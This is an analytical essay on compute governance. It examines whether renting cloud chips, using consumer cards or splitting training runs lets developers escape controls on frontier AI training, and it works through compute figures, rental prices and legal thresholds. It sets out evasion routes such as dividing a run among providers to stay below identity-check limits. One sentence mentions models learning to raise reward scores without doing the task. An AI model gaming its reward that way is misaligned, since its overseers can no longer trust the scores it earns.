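# Whether rented cloud compute and commodity hardware make frontier-scale AI training impossible to control

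## The argument that AI training cannot be controlled, and what it assumes

Compute governance is the attempt to steer or restrict AI through the hardware its developers depend on. "Compute" means the computing work a task takes, or the machines that supply it. The approach relies on the fact that companies train the strongest AI systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments can count chips, license their sale and stop them at a border, which they cannot easily do with ideas or software.

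Critics answer that anyone can rent those chips by the hour. Shops sell powerful graphics cards to the public, software can link distant machines over the internet, and better methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Some conclude that no government can control the training of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of ability at the time.

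### What happens in a training run

The model behind a chatbot consists mostly of billions or even trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights. These determine the model's output for any given input, and a training run sets them. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, much of it from the internet. The chips process a batch of text, adjust the weights so that the predictions fit that batch slightly better, share the changes with one another and move on to the next batch. Later stages make the model useful. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

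AI training consists of arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers. The chips that do this work descend from graphics processors and come in two broad kinds. Data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are made for AI work in large installations. Consumer cards are graphics cards for games and workstations that anyone can buy. A cluster is many chips at one site, connected by very fast links. The chips have to update each other several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, so a slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle.

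Developers buy so much of this hardware because training with more compute has produced better models. As training compute goes up, a model's error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so developers made up the difference by spending more money on ever larger clusters.

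### Why governments look to chips

That paper, by nineteen authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, sets out a detailed case for governing AI through chips. It compares compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people a developer also needs. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, and nobody can recall them once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one developer can use at a time.

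Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. It is detectable because large-scale training needs big buildings with a heavy power supply. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, a size Amazon had recently announced when they wrote, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, whereas nobody has a good measure of talent. In the early 2020s, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Sastry and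 colleagues warned that these market figures could change.

Chips are an appealing point of control partly because the alternatives are worse. The most direct way to check a model would be to examine its internals, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how states might check one another's AI work, judges the methods for doing so inadequate for proving anything to another party. It names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify instead.

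The critics' argument builds on limits to these properties that their advocates had already acknowledged. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its customers are running, and most data centres do plenty of work unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues noted that training spread over many sites or lower-quality hardware might undermine detectability, and that consumer chips, which US export rules did not cover, were growing more powerful.

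### Training, exports and use

A government that decides to regulate chips still has to choose what it wants to control, and people in this debate often conflate three targets.

Controls on training apply to the run itself. Once a run passes a compute threshold set in law, the developer has duties such as assessing the model's risks or reporting serious incidents. The EU's AI Act works this way, and the duties are the same whether the developer owns its chips or rents them. Measurement is the weak spot, because, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, US and British approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

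Export controls apply to chips and depend on who receives them. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and it has revised the terms several times since. For four years these rules covered the chips themselves but not remote use of them. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on the same chip in a third country. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several companies that did this. One of them, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. This was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026.

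In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, issued a rule that it presented as bringing remote access to advanced chips into line with the controls on physical shipment (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

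Controls on use govern who may run finished models, for what purposes and on what scale. Running models for millions of users takes more compute in total than training does, but running a single copy takes very little, perhaps a few dozen chips by the 2024 estimate of Sastry and colleagues. Copies can also spread, because anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and thieves may take those of a closed one. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on use cannot prevent the worst harms without rules on development as well.

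Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds and reporting duties apply to training, while a model's capabilities increasingly depend on how much compute it gets when it runs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining training thresholds, limits on use and checks on cloud customers, arguing that an adversary would find it much harder to evade all three at once.

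INF Tech's rental shows that controls on chip shipments left an easy way around them. It shows much less about whether frontier training can be controlled because, according to Tan, 2,300 chips are enough to adjust an existing frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

### Six premises

Critics usually make their case in pieces. Assembled, it has six premises.

1. The compute that a frontier model takes is for sale or hire.
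2. A developer can rent that compute without anyone identifying or refusing it.
3. Consumer cards, which nobody registers, can stand in for data-centre chips.
4. Developers can join scattered machines into one training run at a tolerable cost.
5. The compute needed for a given ability falls fast, and copying other developers' models shortens the way.
6. A control that some can get round is no control.

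The rest of the argument depends on premise 1, because if only a few known companies could assemble that much compute, it would hardly matter how well a smaller developer could hide. If premise 1 holds, a developer can evade a regulator in two ways. The first is the rental route (premise 2), in which the developer rents data-centre chips from a compute provider, a company that rents out access to chips it runs. The provider either does not know or does not care who the customer is. The second is the consumer-card route, in which the developer buys cards that no authority tracks and links them together.

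The consumer-card route needs both premises 3 and 4. Consumer cards are no use for frontier training unless they can work together on one model. If only data-centre chips will do, scattering them helps a developer less, because whoever sold the chips could have kept a record. The claim that a developer can escape control therefore requires premise 1 and either premise 2 or both premises 3 and 4. An opponent has to refute premise 1 or rule out both routes.

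The routes can also be combined. If providers must check a customer's identity only above a certain amount of compute, a developer might split one run among several providers and stay below the limit at each. The developer is still renting, but this works only if premise 4 holds, at least for a handful of large sites.

Premise 4 covers two different things, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often conflate them. In distributed training, one organisation spreads a run over several of its own clusters. In decentralised training, many independent contributors supply the machines over the internet, and there is no single owner. Big companies use distributed training mostly to cope with a shortage of electricity in any one place. Only decentralised training threatens the idea that a regulator can find a responsible party, and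 success at distributed training is only weak evidence that decentralised training can work.

Premise 5 makes both routes easier, because a developer who needs a tenth of the compute needs a tenth of the rented chips or a tenth of the cards. But the premise is about a fixed level of ability, and the leading companies can use the better methods too, on more chips, to move the frontier. Taken alone, premise 5 implies that the previous best model will soon be cheap to train, but not that anyone can train the current best. How reassuring that is depends on the danger. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a pathogen, falling costs will eventually bring that level to many developers, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

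Premise 6 is a view about what a control is for, whereas the first five are claims about prices, machines and methods that evidence can settle. Even if the first five are all true, they establish only that some developers, somewhere, can train a frontier model without permission. Concluding that control is impossible also requires premise 6. Customs officers do not catch every smuggler, and few people infer that borders have no effect. Without premise 6, the same facts may support a weaker conclusion, that control of training is partial, or that it works for some years and then stops working.

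### Who argues this way, and who resists

The policy writer Dean Ball comes closest to the technical version of the argument. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024, Ball argues that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will bring more and more small firms under rules meant for giants, while raising the threshold would exempt small models with the abilities of older large ones. Ball adds that if identity checks apply only above a compute threshold, evaders know they can avoid them by splitting a training run into small enough pieces, perhaps as few as three or four. But Ball thinks it unlikely that training will ever run on millions of home computers, and says it is not obvious that even the split run will be possible. Ball advises policymakers to assume by default that they do not control AI.

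Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Mueller (2024) holds in *Rethinking AI Governance* that what people call AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing, inseparable from the world's devices, networks, data and software. Mueller therefore argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing", and that governments would do better to regulate particular applications. This argument depends heavily on premise 6, because Mueller treats anything short of total control as failure, and gives little weight to the possibility that frontier training needs a kind of hardware that most computing does not.

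Mueller's research group also raises an objection that depends little on the six premises. It restated the objection in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), written after the AI company Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing frontier development. The group argues that a pause would need every government and every computer firm to comply, and that no one could enforce it on a large state that refused. This problem is separate from that of a developer hiding from its own government, since a state could openly defy a pause even if premises 2, 3 and 4 were all false.

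Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute, told Transformer that fears about scattered training were overstated, because only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even one spread across several locations. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues against premise 2 that compute providers can keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against violations, largely with information they already have. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, considered frontier training over a network of ordinary computers almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Erdil was speaking mainly of pretraining, though, and was much less sure what would happen as developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread out because it needs fewer exchanges between chips.

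## How much compute a frontier model takes

Whether the compute for a frontier model can be bought or rented (premise 1) depends on how much the model takes. Developers usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to work it out, which they can do in two ways.

### Two ways to work out training compute

The first way starts from the model. Training compute, in FLOP, is roughly:

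6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The chips do one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how the parameter should change. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models only the parameters in use count.

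A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Scaling laws are regular curves that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes them as fundamentally about how to divide compute between model size and data.

The second way starts from the hardware:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

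Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), a developer needs about 32,500 chips. The other rows of this table use the same assumptions.

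| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | A model of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 700,000 | 325 | DeepSeek-V2 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 3,250 | Inflection-2 |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 32,500 | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | 163,000 | Grok 4 |

The Claude entry comes from Anthropic, and the others come from Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of more than 3,700 models.

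These chip counts are rough. A developer can use half the chips for twice as long. Lower-precision eight-bit arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's speed, halving the number of chips needed, although the number of operations stays the same. Utilisation also varies from run to run. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million, assuming a price of roughly $2 per H100-hour. That implies about 240 million chip-hours, compared with 350 million in the table. Conversions like these are accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough to distinguish hundreds of chips from tens of thousands.

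### What outsiders had estimated

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The 33 came from a dozen developers. Besides American companies, these included France's Mistral, China's ByteDance and Huawei, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch labelled the Claude figure speculative.

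Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch expected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. The largest training run that Epoch knew of in July 2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Some of these estimates are much better than others. Where a developer had published the size of its model and dataset, or the number of chips and the length of the run, Epoch could apply one of the two formulas. Where the developer had not, Epoch often worked backwards from test scores. It fitted a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute it knew, then used the curve to estimate the other model's compute. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by about five in bad cases. For the Chinese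 model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

Estimating a model's training compute from its scores also tends to give answers that are too high for new models, because training methods improve. A new model scores better than an old one trained with the same compute, and reading compute off the curve mistakes that improvement for extra compute. For this reason, Epoch did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

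Two careful estimates of a model's training compute can differ widely. Epoch AI listed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the run had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days. At 40% utilisation, the two low figures together give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly double the listed figure, and the two high ones give 5.6 × 10^26.

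Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than its predecessor, which can be true only if the higher range for GPT-4.5 is correct. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the last. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP if it had followed that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI instead used a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training, chiefly reinforcement learning, where extra compute led to more improvement.

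By September 2025, the best models were no longer necessarily the ones trained with the most compute. The compute used in the largest training run had been growing about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI noted that month that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so three times that is 6.3 × 10^25, well below 10^26. Epoch expected the gap to be temporary because developers could not keep multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning without soon multiplying total training compute as well. It thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

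### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same on X and wrote that many of the models had used considerably less.

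Kaplan's explanation was that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in what models can do. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the same post also said that a developer that put no limits on its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP.

In May 2026 Tan judged INF Tech's 2,300 rented Blackwell chips far too few to train a new frontier model. A Blackwell chip does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100 at the same precision, so INF Tech had the equivalent of nearly 6,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation those chips would do about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, close to the estimate for GPT-4, and would reach 10^26 in about 17 months. That is too slow to compete with Anthropic, but the 90-day total is within a factor of five or six of 10^26, and the gap is smaller still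 for a model that took "considerably less" than 10^26.

Readers immediately began arguing about which models Anthropic meant. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted by a pseudonymous LessWrong user the day after the disclosure, called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because McCandlish had made clear that the figure included reinforcement learning. A figure for pretraining alone might have left out much of the compute.

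Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute on the same site, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of the models it released in 2026, including ones that pushed the frontier. Its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov guessed that the models below that level include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

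Even on this narrower reading, Nesov lowered an earlier guess for the Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. In a hypothetical case, Nesov supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods that arrived after its pretraining make compute about three times as effective. A developer with those methods would then need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5 now, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has postponed until January 2027, would take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. On the assumptions of the table above, that is nearly 490,000 H100s for 90 days.

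Nesov's reading is the safer one. "Most" of a year's releases includes the small, cheap models that every lab sells alongside its flagship, and the phrase about pushing the frontier would be true if only a couple of the releases were larger. The statement also covers only released models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's own chart included three unreleased internal models. The newest, from November, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index of general ability, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on the market. If the frontier means the best model anywhere, released or not, nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute it took to train.

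The remaining correction is still large. Several models that were at or near the frontier when they came out in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, although extrapolation from past runs had suggested that 10^26 would soon be ordinary. This correction is based on Anthropic and may not apply to its rivals. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than most developers, but acknowledges that the company cannot see other developers' figures.

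### The final run and the research behind it

All the figures so far are for the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Labs also use a great deal of compute before and alongside that run. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that labs report how they use their chips, lists experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, and running existing models to help with this work. Labs also use compute on smaller trials to find out whether a big run is likely to work, and on runs that fail.

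OpenAI's accounts give the best idea of how a frontier developer divides its compute spending. In 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users, according to Epoch AI's reading of documents shown to investors. The research figure includes a guess about how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years, and the documents included projections for the last months of the year. GPT-4.5 was probably the largest training run of the period. Multiplying Epoch's ranges for the run's chips, duration and hourly price gives a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

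Epoch AI also found that final training runs were a small share of research compute at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It measured the shares by spending, though, and shares of FLOP may differ. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, either between jobs or while somebody looks for a bug, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

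More recent figures are cruder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and half for serving users. Anthropic's expenses that year were about $9.7 billion, of which Epoch AI, relying on press reports, attributes $4.1 billion to training models. In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and proposed that other labs do the same. One of its reasons, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

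The final training run is hard to separate from the other work that goes into a model. For example, a lab can train a small model on text written by a larger one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute that went into the larger one. If it should, some models that seem to need little compute actually took much more. Leaving it out would let a developer report a smaller number by moving work out of the final run, without using less compute overall.

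A company that wants to advance the frontier pays for the experiments, including the many that lead nowhere, while somebody who already has the recipe (the design of the model, the mixture of data, the settings, the order of the stages) pays for the final run and perhaps a few trials. On the OpenAI figures, a copier who knew exactly how to make GPT-4.5 could have done it for less than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year, and quite possibly for less than a tenth. Kaplan claims that frontier runs can stay below 10^26 FLOP and that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research. These claims are consistent because the compute goes into finding out what to run.

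Developers behind the frontier seem to need much less compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute.

But a training recipe includes materials as well as instructions. Anthropic has thousands of sets of scored tasks for reinforcement learning, known as environments, according to 机器之心. A rival has to steal, buy or build them, and a badly built environment teaches the model to raise its score without doing the task. According to Epoch AI, the time and testing this stage requires were a large part of why OpenAI did not apply its new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5. A rival that knew the number of parameters and tokens but had none of this material would get a much weaker model from the same FLOP.

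### Where the law draws its lines

Legal thresholds are set in FLOP per model, so they apply to the final training run and any other compute the law counts with it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in that total. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s, and reaching 10^26 takes about 32,500.

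IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's conclusion that if most of the Claude models of 2026 are below 10^26 FLOPs, they are also below the American threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish gives two main reasons. First, a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models, and it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Second, compute has become a poorer guide to how fast the frontier is moving, because so much recent progress has come from algorithms, and AI systems now do more of the work of improving them. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and considers that reasonable.

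A lower threshold has the drawback of covering more developers. On Epoch's list from mid-2025, a dozen companies had a model above 10^25, and only two had an estimate above 10^26. Dean Ball's complaint that fixed thresholds end up covering small firms is stronger at the lower threshold, although a rule limited to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would exempt most of them. A lower threshold would also work only temporarily. If a frontier model can take a third as much compute as it would have a year or two earlier, a threshold of 10^25 will start to miss frontier models too.

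Changing the compute threshold also doesn't help when compute doesn't track ability. Kaplan gives an example while arguing against a different proposal, that labs should limit themselves by how well their models predict text. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3, which relied more on reinforcement learning, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability and o3 scored 149. A limit on prediction would have stopped the weaker model first, and a limit on pretraining compute could easily do the same. This is why McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as at the size of single training runs.

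### Is that much compute for hire?

Frontier-scale compute can be rented. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave. Musk's SpaceX, whose AI arm now develops Grok, has also begun renting out part of its computing capacity, to customers including Anthropic and Google.

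Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five labs were using in December 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, or the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI arm 600,000, with wide margins of error for most of them. The 32,500 chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP are less than 3% of what Anthropic had. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating worldwide at that time, so one such run would have used 0.2% to 0.3% of the total for three months.

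A single site could easily have supplied that much compute. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs each month, equivalent to about four runs of 10^26 FLOP. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double that figure by the end of 2026.

Premise 1 therefore holds for a developer that already has a good recipe and wants the kind of model that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Companies do rent out that much compute, and it is too small a share of all compute for a regulator to notice just by watching the total. However, any provider would recognize the order as an industrial purchase, since 32,500 H100s draw about 40 megawatts before cooling, going by the power figures of Sastry and colleagues.

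The premise is much weaker for the largest models. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next run will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would require nearly half a million H100s for three months. Every lab known to have had that many at the end of 2025 was a well-known company or belonged to one. The premise is weaker still for a developer that has to work out its own training methods, because it needs compute for years of experiments as well as for the final run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on that compute in 2024, when its whole fleet was less than a quarter of the size it reached a year later.

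## Who can rent that much compute, and at what price

Anyone with a credit card can rent a powerful AI chip within minutes. But evading controls by renting (premise 2) requires a provider to supply thousands of chips, close together and for months, to a customer it has not identified or chooses not to refuse. Whether such a provider exists depends on both the law and how the rental market works.

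### Who rents out chips

The biggest providers are among the hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest fleets of data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all rent out AI chips, while Meta, the fifth, has no cloud business. *Cheapest H100 rental per hour* (2026), an anonymous price tracker, found in June that hyperscalers rented out H100s only in whole servers of eight, at $7 to $12 per chip-hour. Amazon also sells "capacity blocks", which customers pay for in advance. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists these at $47.76 an hour per server, or $5.97 per chip. Hyperscalers also supply most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, which came to more than a million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025.

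Specialised AI clouds, often called neoclouds, rent out little besides AI chips, which is one reason they charge less. They seek orders of very different sizes. Lambda appeals to developers and start-ups that need one chip or a handful immediately, according to Sacra's *Lambda's H100 Price Advantage*, while CoreWeave built its business around large training clusters and bigger committed contracts.

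Marketplaces such as Vast.ai and Akash list spare machines from many owners and have the lowest prices. The same tracker listed H100s on Vast.ai for about $0.95 an hour. The cheapest offers are usually interruptible, meaning the owner can take the chip back at short notice.

For training, the connections between chips matter as much as the chips. Each of the eight H100s in a standard server can exchange data with the others at up to 900 gigabytes per second. Connecting thousands of servers takes a second high-speed network, which the data centre's owner has to plan and install along with the chips. A customer who rents a hundred servers from a hundred owners on a marketplace can connect them only over the internet, and has to rely on methods for training across scattered machines.

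### What an hour costs

Renting H100s became more expensive in 2026, which is unusual for a chip released in 2022. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price under a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of neocloud transactions at $2.74 in mid-October and the median advertised rate at $3.53. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

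On-demand prices range from about $2 to $12 because "H100 rental" covers several products, including a single interruptible card and a server with guaranteed availability and technical support. Narahari (2026) makes this point in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, on the website of Akash, which sells one of these products.

Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If a Blackwell chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, that is $3.40 per H100 equivalent, about a quarter less than Nebius charges for an H100. The saving may not last. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200's implied rental price had reached $9.52 by 28 November, while the newer B300 cost $10.85.

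A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and smaller runs take proportionately less. At four of these prices, the final training run would cost:

| Training compute (FLOP) | One-year contract, March 2026 ($2.35) | Neocloud transactions, October 2026 ($2.74) | Nebius on demand, October 2026 ($4.50) | Amazon capacity blocks, October 2026 ($5.97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
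| 10^24 | $1.6 million | $1.9 million | $3.2 million | $4.2 million |
| 10^25 | $16 million | $19 million | $32 million | $42 million |
| 10^26 | $165 million | $192 million | $315 million | $418 million |

These sums could be off by a factor of two, as could the chip-hours they are based on, and they exclude experiments, failed runs and staff. They are still small by the industry's standards. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP at the October transaction price would cost about 2% of that.

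The largest runs cost much more. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. Renting H100s for that much compute at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $1.8 billion, and finishing in 90 days would require about 306,000 of them.

Cost alone therefore excludes very few developers at 10^24 FLOP, since a small start-up could afford a training run of that size. At 10^26 FLOP, many companies could still afford one, as could any government that wanted to.

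### Why the hourly price misleads

The table assumes that a developer can buy any number of chip-hours at the listed price, but in 2026 even small orders often couldn't be filled at that price. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of chip early in the year, and customers who had capacity were keeping it despite price rises. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A newcomer also has to compete with the leading labs for new capacity. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending.

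Advertised prices also mostly describe small orders. The October median that EconoTimes reported came from 36 listings by 34 providers, and a listing of $4.50 for one chip does not mean the provider has 32,500 of them free, in one place, on one network. A developer who wants that many must negotiate, and the provider will probably want a commitment longer than three months. If it insists on a year, 32,500 H100s at the March contract price of $2.35 would cost about $670 million, four times the figure in the table. The developer could use the other nine months for experiments or serving customers, or try to sublet the chips, but it would first need the money or credit for the full year.

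A provider in this position has a financial reason to find out who the customer is. If it sets aside 32,500 chips for a year and the customer stops paying in the second month, it has lost other business and may still owe money on the hardware. It will want to see accounts, investors or a parent company before it signs, even if no law requires it. This check is weak, because a rich customer with bad intentions would pass it, but it does make it hard to rent this much compute anonymously.

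A small run faces far fewer obstacles. Finishing 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes about 325 H100s, or 41 servers, which is a large order for a marketplace but a modest one for a neocloud. A run of 10^25 FLOP, with 3,250 chips, is an intermediate case. A start-up with investors could plausibly get the contract, but would probably have to talk to the provider's sales department first.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

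The number of providers that could fill an order for a frontier run depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated the world's stock in December 2025 at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, counting Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. The largest data centres held about 300,000 each, less than 2% of the total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, used later Epoch figures that also include AMD's chips and estimated that about 20 million were sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Some of those were not yet running, because a cluster can take months to install after delivery.

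Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reported that total capacity had been growing about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the amount added each quarter had grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year. At rates between those two, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become 50 to 65 million by the end of 2026. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

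At the end of 2025, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied at most 0.3% of the world's compute for 90 days. A year later, the same run would therefore occupy less than 0.1%.

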